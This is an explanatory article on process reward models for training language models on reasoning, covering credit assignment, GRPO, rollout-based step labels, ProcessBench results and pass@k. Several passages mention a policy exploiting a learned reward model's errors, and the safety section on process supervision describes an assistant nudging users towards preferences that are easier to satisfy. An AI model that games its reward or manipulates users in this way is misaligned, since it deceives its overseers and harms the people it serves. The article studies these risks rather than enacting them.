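# Process reward models in reinforcement learning for reasoning, and whether they reach behaviours the base model rarely produces

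## Rewards for answers, rewards for steps, and the problem of credit

A process reward model (PRM) reads a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step. Researchers use PRMs to train language models on mathematics and other tasks with long written solutions. They more commonly train for reasoning without a PRM, using an outcome reward, which is a single score for the whole trace (the full text of a solution attempt, from the problem to the final answer). A program compares the language model's final answer with the known answer and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not, regardless of the working. A process reward is a score for one step of the trace, usually a line or a paragraph.

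*Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training language models, describes OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first successful uses of training on checked answers. In one example, the model must add up the primes below 20, and a script extracts its answer, 77, and returns a reward of 1 because it is correct. During training, the model samples several answers to each of many questions, and an update makes the correct ones more likely. This repeats on the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. Lambert says this training makes robust the behaviours that work only occasionally in the base model, which is the pretrained language model before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

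*VeriGate* (2026), which combines both kinds of reward, describes the trade-off between them. A trustworthy answer check is hard to cheat, but it does not directly show which steps were useful. A PRM provides that information, but it is a learned model, so it can be biased or badly calibrated, and training can exploit its mistakes.

### A solution as a series of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and at some point collects a reward. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) applies this scheme to written solutions. The state is the problem plus the steps written so far, and the action is the next step, which in the paper's experiments ends at a line break. The language model is the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible next step in a given state. The state and action fully determine the next state,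 because it is the existing text with the new step added. Many papers instead treat each token (a word or word fragment) as an action, and the same mathematics applies.

A reward for the final answer comes long after most of the decisions that led to it. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts a typical trace at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and reports an average of about 23,000 for DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The model receives one bit of feedback at the end of the trace. Working out how much each step contributed to the result is the credit assignment problem.

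Two quantities make "contributed" precise. The value of a partial solution is the probability that a given model reaches a correct answer from there. Anyone with access to the model can estimate it: feed in the partial solution, sample a number of continuations (rollouts), and count the fraction that end correctly. The advantage of a step is the change in value that the step brings about. Writing $s_t$ for the state before step $t$, $a_t$ for the step itself and $V$ for value,

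$$A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The value of a partial solution depends on the model that continues it. A strong model may easily complete a half-finished proof that a weak model never could. Along a single trace, advantages sum to the final reward minus the value at the start, as *OPPO* (2026) notes in proposing a method for token-level credit.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used rollouts to estimate the advantage of each step on part of MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that most steps barely changed the chance of success. In their example trace, one step contains the key insight, and after it the model always finishes correctly.

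Training uses the advantage through the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the expected reward goes up:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to step $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the expectation runs over traces that the model itself samples. For each sampled step, the gradient term is the direction of parameter change that makes the step more likely in that state. The advantage sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses it. Only sampled steps enter the sum, so the update does not directly reinforce a step that the model never samples, however high its advantage would have been.

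### One score for every token

Nobody knows the true advantages, so each training method must estimate them. PPO, an older and widely used algorithm, trains a second network to predict the value of every partial solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that on reasoning tasks this network barely beat random guessing at ranking alternative next steps.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which drops the second network. The model samples a group of solutions to the same problem (64 in the original run), and each solution gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token in that solution as its advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this from the policy gradient,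 leaving aside two stabilising terms of the full algorithm. It proves that with a reward only at the end, a decisive insight and the filler around it receive identical credit, so GRPO can distinguish good solutions from bad ones but not good steps from bad ones within a solution.

Giving every token in a trace the same credit can still reinforce helpful steps. A helpful step appears more often in correct traces than in wrong ones, so over many samples its updates are positive on balance, while the updates to filler roughly cancel. Uniform credit does make the updates noisy, though more samples can reduce the noise. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) attributes the high variance of early methods to giving every token the same return.

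When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. This is harmless if all the attempts are right, but if all are wrong, the model learns nothing from a problem it still fails. The main difficulty with rarely solved problems is sampling a success at all. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, about 94 in every 100 groups of 64 attempts will contain no success. When a group does contain a single success, GRPO weights it heavily, because dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of nearly 8, against about −0.13 for each failure.

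### Five steps and one error

Suppose we ask a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but this counts the 6 multiples of 15 twice, so the right answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The model writes a five-step solution that adds the 6 instead of subtracting it and gets 59.

Suppose this trace belongs to a group of eight five-step solutions, four right and four wrong, and each wrong one has its mistake in step four. The values below are invented for illustration. The step scores come from an ideal judge that gives 1 to a correct step and 0 to a step that is wrong or rests on an error.

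| Step | Value after the step | Advantage | Credit from the final answer (GRPO) | Step score | Credit from summed step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 33 multiples of 3 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 2. There are 20 multiples of 5 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| 3. There are 6 multiples of both | 0.90 | +0.40 | −1 | 1 | −3.5 |
| 4. The total is 33 + 20 + 6 = 59 | 0.05 | −0.85 | −1 | 0 | −4 |
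| 5. The answer is 59 | 0 | −0.05 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

With an outcome reward, the trace scores 0 in a group with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each step gets an advantage of −1. The update discourages the observation about multiples of 15, the best step in the solution, as strongly as it discourages the mistake. The four correct traces in the group will make the same observation more likely again, and GRPO relies on this averaging.

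The advantages are quite different. Steps one and two are correct but don't change the chance of success, because the model would have counted those multiples correctly anyway. Step three raises that chance, and step four reduces it to a small value. The remaining chance comes from rollouts in which the model corrects the mistake.

The step scores also identify the error, but they measure whether a step is correct, while the advantage measures whether it helped. A PRM can learn to predict either one, depending on where its labels come from, such as human judgement or rollouts.

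The last column follows the rule that *DeepSeekMath* gives for combining GRPO with a PRM. The algorithm normalises all step scores across the group, which turns each 1 into +0.5 and each 0 into −2, then credits every token with the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. The error rightly gets the strongest penalty, but the three sound steps before it also come out heavily negative because their sums include the negative scores that follow. So even a perfect step judge does not solve the credit problem by itself. The formula that turns scores into updates also affects how much of the judge's information reaches the right step. Kazemnejad and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the advantage column directly, which requires much more sampling. They run rollouts from each intermediate point and give every token in a step that step's own advantage.

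### Faster learning and wider reach

Better credit assignment might help a model learn faster, arriving at much the same solutions with fewer samples or less computation. It might also widen the model's reach, letting it find solutions it would almost never have written before training. These are separate effects, but researchers often claim both at once. Setlur and colleagues, for instance, report that their step rewards make training five to six times more sample-efficient, and that the trained model solves hard problems on which very heavy sampling from its starting point fails.

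*VinePPO* provides fairly clean evidence about training speed. Kazemnejad and colleagues kept PPO's settings, the answer check and the initial model fixed and changed only how the algorithm estimates advantages. Their version surpassed the best accuracy of the competing methods in as little as a third of the wall-clock time. But they scored every model on single attempts, so the comparison doesn't show whether training produced solutions that the base model rarely finds.

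Theory suggests a limit on how much step rewards can speed up learning. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from a fixed set of recorded traces is statistically no harder with total rewards than with step rewards, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tightens that factor to one linear in the number of steps, which still leaves room for a substantial gain when traces have hundreds of steps. The 2025 theorem also assumes that the recorded data contain, often enough, the states and actions that a good policy would visit. When the state is the entire text so far, only one trace leads to any given final step, so this amounts to assuming that the model that produced the data already writes whole good solutions at a reasonable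 rate. The theorem therefore doesn't address whether step rewards help a model reach solutions it rarely writes.

The usual yardstick for reach is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled traces is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Putting a measured success rate into this formula gives a biased estimate, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw a larger number of samples $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

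$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include a correct one. The choice of k matters enormously. Their code model solved 28.8% of a set of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats pass@1 as a measure of sampling efficiency and pass@k at large k as a measure of what a model can solve at all. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also uses pass@256 as a proxy for the limit of what a model can solve. For example, if a model's success rate on a problem rises from 20% to 80%, its pass@1 quadruples, but its pass@256 was already practically 100%. If the success rate rises from one in ten thousand to one in ten, pass@256 goes from about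 2.5% to nearly 100%. Researchers disagree about how training affects pass@k at large k.

The measure has weaknesses. Yue and colleagues point out that in mathematics a model given many attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so they read some of the solutions by hand. They add that with an astronomically large k even random text would eventually contain a correct solution, so a claim that a model "can solve" a problem is meaningful only for a given number of attempts. Results also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the output is. Chen and colleagues found that for one of their models the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred.

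Any claim about reach also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. The starting policy is the model from which a given reinforcement learning run begins, and it is often not the base model. The run in *DeepSeekMath* started from a model already tuned on worked solutions. Yue and colleagues started from pretrained models in mathematics, but in code they compared models that had already been instruction-tuned or had learned from a stronger model's traces. Setlur and colleagues use "base policy" to mean the policy under training. Fine-tuning can make some of the base model's solutions rarer, and if a later run brings them back, they will look new when the only comparison is with the starting policy. Fine-tuning can also teach solutions that the base model lacked, and a comparison with the base model would then credit reinforcement learning with something the fine-tuning did.

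Step rewards do not obviously affect which behaviours a model can reach. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that maximising step rewards leads to the same behaviour as maximising the outcome, provided that whatever ranks best by total step reward also ranks best by outcome. Potential-based shaping, which rewards the rise in some fixed score of the state, preserves the best behaviour because the rises over a whole trace add up to the final score minus the starting score, so a detour earns nothing. Giving one point for every correct line can break the condition, since a trace can accumulate correct lines that don't help reach the answer. Setlur and colleagues observe that if the step reward is the current policy's own advantage, even the gradient is the same as with the outcome reward alone, so the step reward only makes the gradient estimate less noisy.

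But real training stops well short of the optimum, and the model learns only from what it samples. Two rewards with the same best policy can therefore produce very different models after a few thousand updates. This is why step rewards might help a model reach behaviours it rarely produces. When every attempt in a group fails, an outcome reward gives no signal, but step scores can still separate an attempt that got halfway from one that went wrong at once. *RLVP* (2026), which discusses models that act over many turns, argues that a denser reward helps precisely when it creates such differences, and only in states the policy can reach. It adds that partial success is itself rare on hard tasks. Some methods forgo this signal by design. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) rewards steps that resemble those in successful traces, and provably keeps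 the best policy unchanged. But if the model has never solved a problem, its attempts at that problem include no successful traces to match.

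## Where step scores come from, from PRM800K to prompted judges

Step scores can separate one failed attempt from another, but few tasks have a program that can check an intermediate step as easily as a final answer. The first experiments paid people to score the steps. Later ones used rollouts instead, and some of the latest prompt a general-purpose model to judge the steps.

### Human labels and the case for them

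*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human readers find at least one wrong step. In one of the paper's examples, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly answers that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its solution includes the claim that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

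To get labels for a PRM, the team showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step stated something incorrect, or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing the step. The team labelled every earlier step correct, and the marked step and every later step incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. For comparison, the team also trained an outcome reward model (ORM), which reads a partial solution and predicts whether the final answer will be right.

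They then ran expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning that alternates between searching for good solutions and fine-tuning on them. In the PRM version, the model wrote 96 candidates for each step, and the search kept the one with the highest PRM score until the solution reached an answer. The ORM version sampled 96 complete solutions and kept the one with the highest score. A third version kept solutions whose final answer was correct. All three started from a model the team had fine-tuned on human-written solutions.

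| Training | Final-answer error, single answer | Final-answer error, reward model chooses among 96 | Trace error after that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human solutions only | 41.1% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| + reinforcement learning on final answers | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| + reinforcement learning on ORM scores | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| + reinforcement learning on PRM scores | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

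Training on PRM scores did no better than training on ORM scores, and for single answers it barely beat training on final answers. Most of the improvement in the right-hand columns came from choosing among 96 samples, which also helps the fine-tuned model without any reinforcement learning. The trace errors are also noisy, as the last figure in the table is 0.5% if both raters had to object to a step and 7.1% if only one did.

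The ORM did so well because it had learned something close to step judgement. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the network than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. Without any reward model, a prompted model trained only on final answers had almost the same final-answer error as the model that imitated human solutions (23.5% against 22.3%), but its reasoning was worse, with a trace error of 19.8% against 11.4%.

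The following year, OpenAI moved to harder problems and far more labels. A team including Hunter Lightman and Karl Cobbe collected PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human judgements of single steps in model-written solutions to MATH problems. Each label rates a step as good, neutral or bad. In the main test, described in OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the researchers sampled many solutions to each problem, had a reward model pick one, and checked its answer. The solutions the PRM picked had the correct answer for 78% of a representative set of 500 test problems. The PRM beat an outcome-trained reward model at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number increased.

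OpenAI used the step labels to train only the scorer, and the model that wrote the solutions received no reinforcement learning from it, although the announcement opens with the claim that OpenAI trained a model by rewarding each correct step. The scorer could only find a correct solution that the model had already written, so the 78% is not evidence about what training on step scores would do.

Both teams also gave safety reasons for process supervision. OpenAI argued that it trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse, while an outcome reward may reinforce a bad process that happens to end well. Safer methods often perform worse, a loss known as an alignment tax, but OpenAI reported a negative tax, meaning that process supervision improved performance. Uesato and colleagues made a more specific argument about tampering. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction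 could increase its reward by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, an action earns no extra reward for shifting their preferences later, so training does not encourage such nudging.

The argument requires raters who understand the task, and Uesato and colleagues add that the written steps may not match the network's internal reasoning. A LessWrong commenter, responding to a copy of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, objected that OpenAI's results concern capability and connect to safety only by analogy. That seems right, since neither experiment included a task in which manipulating anyone would have helped the model. The trace errors above are the closest thing to a test of the claim in either experiment.

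### Eight rollouts per step

Human labels are expensive, especially for hard mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) does without annotators by redefining a good step as one that could lead to the correct answer. A second model, the completer, continues the solution several times from the end of each step, and a program checks the final answers. The step's soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them do and 0 otherwise.

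In the earlier counting problem, the model wrongly adds the overlap in step four. Suppose the completer runs eight rollouts from each step, with the following invented results.

| Step | True value | Successes in 8 rollouts | Soft label | Hard label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 33 multiples of 3 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 1 | correct |
| 2. There are 20 multiples of 5 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.625 | 1 | correct |
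| 3. There are 6 multiples of both | 0.90 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 | correct |
| 4. The total is 33 + 20 + 6 = 59 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | incorrect |
| 5. The answer is 59 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | incorrect |

Step two has a higher soft label than step one, although both have the same true value. With eight rollouts, soft labels for a true value of 0.5 have a standard deviation of about 0.18, so a difference of this size could easily be sampling noise. The hard label for step four is a worse mistake, because it marks a faulty step as good after the completer corrected the error in just one of eight rollouts. A faulty step with a true value of 0.05 is marked good about 19% of the time with four rollouts, 34% with eight and 96% with 64, so more rollouts make the hard label less reliable on such steps.

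Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from four rollouts of a 70-billion-parameter completer were right 86% of the time, but their accuracy fell as rollouts were added, while soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. They still trained their PRM on hard labels because these fit into ordinary language-model training, and they found no substantial difference in how well PRMs trained on hard and soft labels picked solutions. For the full training set, they used a 7-billion-parameter completer to run eight rollouts per step on roughly 440,000 solutions.

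The team then used the PRM as a reward in PPO, scoring the end of each step. This raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with a single score from an ORM reached 81.8% and 31.3%, about two points lower on each benchmark. For a second model, LLaMA2-7B, the PRM's advantage on MATH was 0.8 points. The ORM was also a learned model, so the experiment does not show how the PRM would have compared with a reward that simply checked the final answer. All these figures come from one greedy answer per problem, so they do not show whether the trained model could solve anything that its starting policy could not.

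Another of their results points to a possible problem with using a fixed PRM during training. Before reinforcement learning, letting the PRM choose among 256 solutions beat taking the most common answer on a 500-problem MATH test, 37.3% to 35.1%. After reinforcement learning, taking the most common answer did better, 42.3% to 41.1%. Wang and colleagues think the original PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the improved model.

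### Correct steps and promising steps

Human labels and rollout labels are both called process supervision, but a human label records whether a step is correct, while a rollout label predicts whether a particular model will succeed from that step.

Correctness checks and rollouts score a step differently when the step is valid but unlikely to lead to the right answer. For example, a small model could start computing the sum 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + … + 1/(99·100) by putting all 99 fractions over a common denominator. This is correct, but it leads to arithmetic that the model will almost certainly get wrong. The model could instead write each term as 1/*n* − 1/(*n*+1), after which nearly everything cancels and the answer is 99/100. A correctness checker would pass both first steps, while rollouts would give the first a score near zero and the second a high one.

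For reinforcement learning, rollout labels seem more useful than judgements of whether a step is correct, because they favour steps that are likely to lead to a correct answer. But using them gives up part of the safety argument. The protection that Uesato and colleagues described depends on not judging steps by their consequences, and rollouts would rate a dubious step highly if it reliably produced a high-scoring outcome.

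Human labelling rules differ on dead ends. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs beyond mathematics, uses rules that accept a logical step even if it ultimately leads in the wrong direction. The DeepMind rule counts a dead end that the solver must undo as a major mistake, so labelling under it already involved some forecasting of where a step would lead.

Rollout labels have a more serious problem on hard tasks, where step scores were supposed to help. If no rollout succeeds, the soft and hard labels are zero for every step, good or bad. Suppose a completer succeeds once in a thousand tries from every point of a five-step solution. With eight rollouts per step, all 40 rollouts fail 96% of the time. A human judge doesn't have this problem, because a person can recognise a correct step without anyone finishing the solution.

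There are several ways to get non-zero step scores on problems the policy rarely solves, but each has a drawback. Running more rollouts yields proportionally more successes, but if one in a thousand succeeds, it takes about 700 to have an even chance of seeing one. A PRM trained on easier problems will give non-zero scores on a hard one, but those scores are extrapolations that no success has confirmed. A different completer may succeed where the policy fails, and Setlur and colleagues measure progress under a second model. The quality of the labels then depends on that model's training. When Wang and colleagues removed the questions behind their 160 hand-labelled steps from the completer's training data, its labels were markedly further from the human ones. They concluded that a completer should be trained on the questions in advance.

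### How well trained PRMs find errors

Researchers at first judged PRMs mostly by how well they picked the best of many solutions, but the results also depend on the model that writes the solutions. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests error-finding directly, using 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from four datasets, ranging from grade school to olympiad level. For each solution, a scorer must identify the first wrong step or declare all steps correct. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics supplied the reference labels. Solutions were kept only if three of at most five annotators agreed, and about 30% were discarded. On flawed solutions to the hardest problems, the first three experts agreed less than half the time, so human step labels also become less reliable as problems get harder.

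In the annotations, the share of solutions with correct final answers that contained at least one error was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A large part of the outcome reward on olympiad problems may therefore go to faulty reasoning. Rollout labels are affected just as badly, because a flawed step counts as a success if the solution still reaches the right answer through luck or self-correction.

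Zheng and colleagues scored each system by F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed and clean solutions, so a system that approves everything gets zero. The table gives some of their results, all for models from 2024 or earlier.

| Scorer | Source of its judgement | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | rollout labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
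| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, tuned on PRM800K | human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | prompt only | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | prompt only | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | prompt only | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the weak results of rollout-trained PRMs to their labels. They argue that rollout labels depend heavily on the model that generated them, so they transfer badly to other models' solutions, and that flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer produces misleading labels. Both objections are plausible, but the first two rows differ in the underlying network as well as in the labels. The benchmark also tests correctness, whereas rollout-trained PRMs learn to predict success. The human labels allow a closer comparison. The same Qwen model averaged 19.9 with only a prompt, so training on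 PRM800K added more than 36 points.

This seems to conflict with *Math-Shepherd*, where a PRM trained on rollout labels beat one trained on PRM800K, but that test measured how well the PRMs chose among solutions by a LLaMA model. Wang and colleagues attribute the win to having four times as much data, drawn from models closer to the one that wrote the test solutions, whereas PRM800K contains solutions by GPT-4. A PRM can be good at ranking solutions from a familiar model and still be poor at locating errors in solutions from unfamiliar models.

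*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), by several of the *ProcessBench* researchers, combines rollout labels with judgments from a language model prompted to assess each step. The two sources should fail in different ways. When a rollout recovers from a faulty step and reaches the right answer, the step can be wrongly labelled correct, but the error is still visible in the text for the judge to detect. According to *R-PRM* (2025), adding the judge helps reduce label noise, though good step-level data remains scarce. The problem persists in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which reports a very low F1 on ProcessBench for a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels, and the best overall result for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had additional large-scale process supervision.

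Other groups look for cleaner labels from other sources. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic verification to construct solutions with controlled errors, so the position of the first mistake is known. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) takes its labels from a teacher model that is a mixture of experts, a network that routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The label for a step is the confidence of that routing. A smaller PRM learns to predict these scores, and at test time the model rewrites its solution from the lowest-scoring step onwards. These routing labels need no successful rollout, so they cannot all collapse to zero on a hard problem. However, they measure the teacher's confidence, which can be high even when the teacher is wrong.

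### Rollouts as the reward itself

A PRM can go stale, and the policy can learn to exploit it, so there is reason to do without one. The rollouts used to label steps for a PRM can instead supply the reward directly, if the current policy runs them during training. Kazemnejad and colleagues did this for PPO. In *ProcessThinker*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2026) did it for GRPO, using an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about videos. They first fine-tuned the model to write its reasoning in marked steps. During reinforcement learning, the policy then ran four rollouts from each of up to six steps, and each step's score was the fraction of its rollouts that ended in the right answer.

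| Model | Average accuracy on four video benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned model | 56.30% |
| After fine-tuning on marked steps | 53.83% |
| + outcome reward only | 57.55% |
| + outcome and process reward | 57.91% |
| + process reward only | 59.72% |

Of the trained versions, the one using only process rewards did best on every benchmark. Its largest lead over outcome rewards was 3.8 points, on a benchmark of mathematical questions about videos. Wu and colleagues read this as evidence for step-level credit, but their formula averages the step scores into one number for the whole trace, and GRPO then gives every token in the trace the same advantage. The rollouts do change which traces the update favours, since a nearly correct trace can now outrank one that was hopeless from the start. Some of the gain may also come from a less noisy reward, because each trace's score draws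 on up to 24 rollouts. The comparison also allows the process reward more computation. With four traces per question, it can require 96 extra rollouts, while the outcome reward requires none. Wu and colleagues name this extra computation as the method's main limitation.

A threshold in the formula makes the zero-label problem worse. If a trace's average step score is below 0.5, the formula replaces that average with a penalty, and in the process-only version a bonus for the number of steps cancels the penalty. All such traces then receive the same reward, apart from differences due to formatting. The five-step solution to the counting problem has an average of 0.39, so its useful third step would get no credit. On a problem that the policy usually fails, most traces would fall below the threshold, and the process reward would do little to distinguish them.

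Rollout scores also suit agents, which are models that act over many turns in an environment. Actions such as opening a fridge or clicking a link are neither true nor false, so correctness is a poor criterion for scoring them. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) alternates between training a PRM on rollout success rates and improving the policy against it. On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, its 3-billion-parameter models outperformed baselines built on GPT-4o. The paper also proposes a variant that learns step rewards from demonstrations, without outcome labels. *AgentPRM* (2025), a separate paper, scores actions by their promise and progress instead of their correctness.

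### Asking a general model

The bottom rows of the ProcessBench table suggested that there may be no need to train a PRM if a general model with a prompt finds errors better than a purpose-built one. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) tested this idea with agents. Its judge is a commercial "decision model", which answers yes/no questions with probabilities. The judge reads the log of an episode and estimates the probability that each step made progress towards completing the task. The method standardises these probabilities within each group of rollouts and adds them to the advantage that GRPO computes from the outcome. Unlike the average in *ProcessThinker*, this gives individual steps their own credit.

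The policy had 1.5 billion parameters. On ALFWorld, GRPO alone brought it to 66.3% success in rooms seen during training and 63.7% in new rooms, averaged over three runs. Adding the step scores raised these rates to 90.0% and 92.9%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, they raised success from 59.1% to 72.2%. The scores added less, about two to seven points, to two methods that already assign step credit by comparing rollouts that pass through the same state. Scoring took less than 2% of the training time.

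The judge also avoids the zero-label problem, at least here. In the first training iteration, all eight rollouts failed in 9 of 16 task groups on ALFWorld and in 14 of 16 on WebShop. Rollout success rates would have given little information about which steps were better, but the judge still gave the steps different scores. In the ALFWorld groups without a success, steps that explored somewhere new or handled an object made up a fifth of all steps but nearly all of the top-scoring tenth.

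The judge can see in the log whether the episode succeeded, so its scores partly repeat the outcome reward. Fan and colleagues do not know what data the judge was trained on, and it could include these public benchmarks. Even when the judge is asked a sensible question, its scores can create a bad incentive. On WebShop, the untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so buying scored low and searching scored high. Training on the pooled scores would have taught the agent to browse more and buy less. The team noticed this before training and compared each action only with actions of the same type. They acknowledge that the added term can change which behaviour the policy converges to.

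Results on ALFWorld's heating tasks suggest that training might reach behaviours the base model rarely produces. The untrained policy completed none of these tasks in the evaluation, and after training with the judge's scores it completed 94.0%. But GRPO without step scores also raised completion from zero to 74.7%. Each figure comes from a single attempt per episode, so the untrained policy may have a small success rate that many attempts would have revealed.

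## The argument that repeated training can make a rare solution common

Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their trained versions when both get enough attempts, and concluded that training on final answers mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. Readers discussing the paper online responded with the example of a task that takes twenty steps in a row, each of which the base model gets right half the time. The model would complete this task once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about once in a million. A pass@256 test would find a success about 0.02% of the time, so the task would look impossible. Yet each correct step is common for this model, and training that makes each step reliable would let it complete the task nearly every time.

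The argument so far applies to any kind of training. Step rewards matter because they reduce the sampling needed to find something to reinforce. With an outcome reward, the model has to produce a complete correct solution, which takes about a million full attempts. With a perfect step checker, which tests after each step whether the solution is correct so far, the model can resample each step until it passes, then continue from there. Each step takes two tries on average, so the whole solution takes about 40 step samples.

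However, the checker now has to solve part of the problem. If only one sequence of steps is right, anyone could recover the solution from a perfect checker by testing possible steps one at a time. The argument is therefore only useful where judging a step is easier than finding it. This is often true in mathematics, where a clever substitution may be hard to think of but easy to verify. But the checker must also reject valid steps that don't lead to a solution, and recognising those is harder.

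### How the odds compound

Unlike the search above, training changes what the model samples next. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. Suppose also that each update multiplies the odds of a good step, meaning its probability divided by the probability of everything else, by *e*, about 2.72. This happens if the update multiplies the probability of every possible step by the exponential of its reward, with a reward of 1 for the good step and 0 for the rest, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* uses a policy update of the same form, with estimated values in place of the rewards.

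| Updates | Chance of each good step | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 0.0006% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 6% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 33% |
| 4 | 95.9% | 66% |

Over three updates, the chance of a single step triples, while the chance of the whole solution rises more than 50,000-fold.

An outcome reward could produce a similar climb if sampling were unlimited. Applying the same rule to whole traces multiplies the odds of the complete solution by *e* with each update, which raises its probability to 49% after twelve updates. But the model has to sample a success before it can reinforce one. A group of 64 traces has only a 0.04% chance of containing a complete solution, so the first success would take about 2,600 groups on average. Step rewards therefore help here mainly by greatly reducing the number of samples needed, though they also save a few updates.

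The table is calculated as if every update trains all ten steps. In ordinary training the model writes whole traces, and after an early mistake the later steps no longer build on a correct partial solution. Of the first 64 traces, about 19 get the first step right, six get the first two right, and two get the first three right. Most likely, none gets beyond the fourth. Even perfect labels on these traces would contain no information about how to finish the solution.

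Repeated training overcomes this problem. The first update strengthens the early steps, so more of the next traces reach the middle of the solution, and the next update can strengthen the steps there. As a rough approximation, suppose an update strengthens a step only when the group is expected to contain at least one trace that is correct through that step. The first round then strengthens the first three steps, the second round the first four, the third round the first six, and the sixth round all ten. After the sixth round, the model completes the solution about 25% of the time. This is slower than the table suggests, but still far faster than waiting for a fully correct trace.

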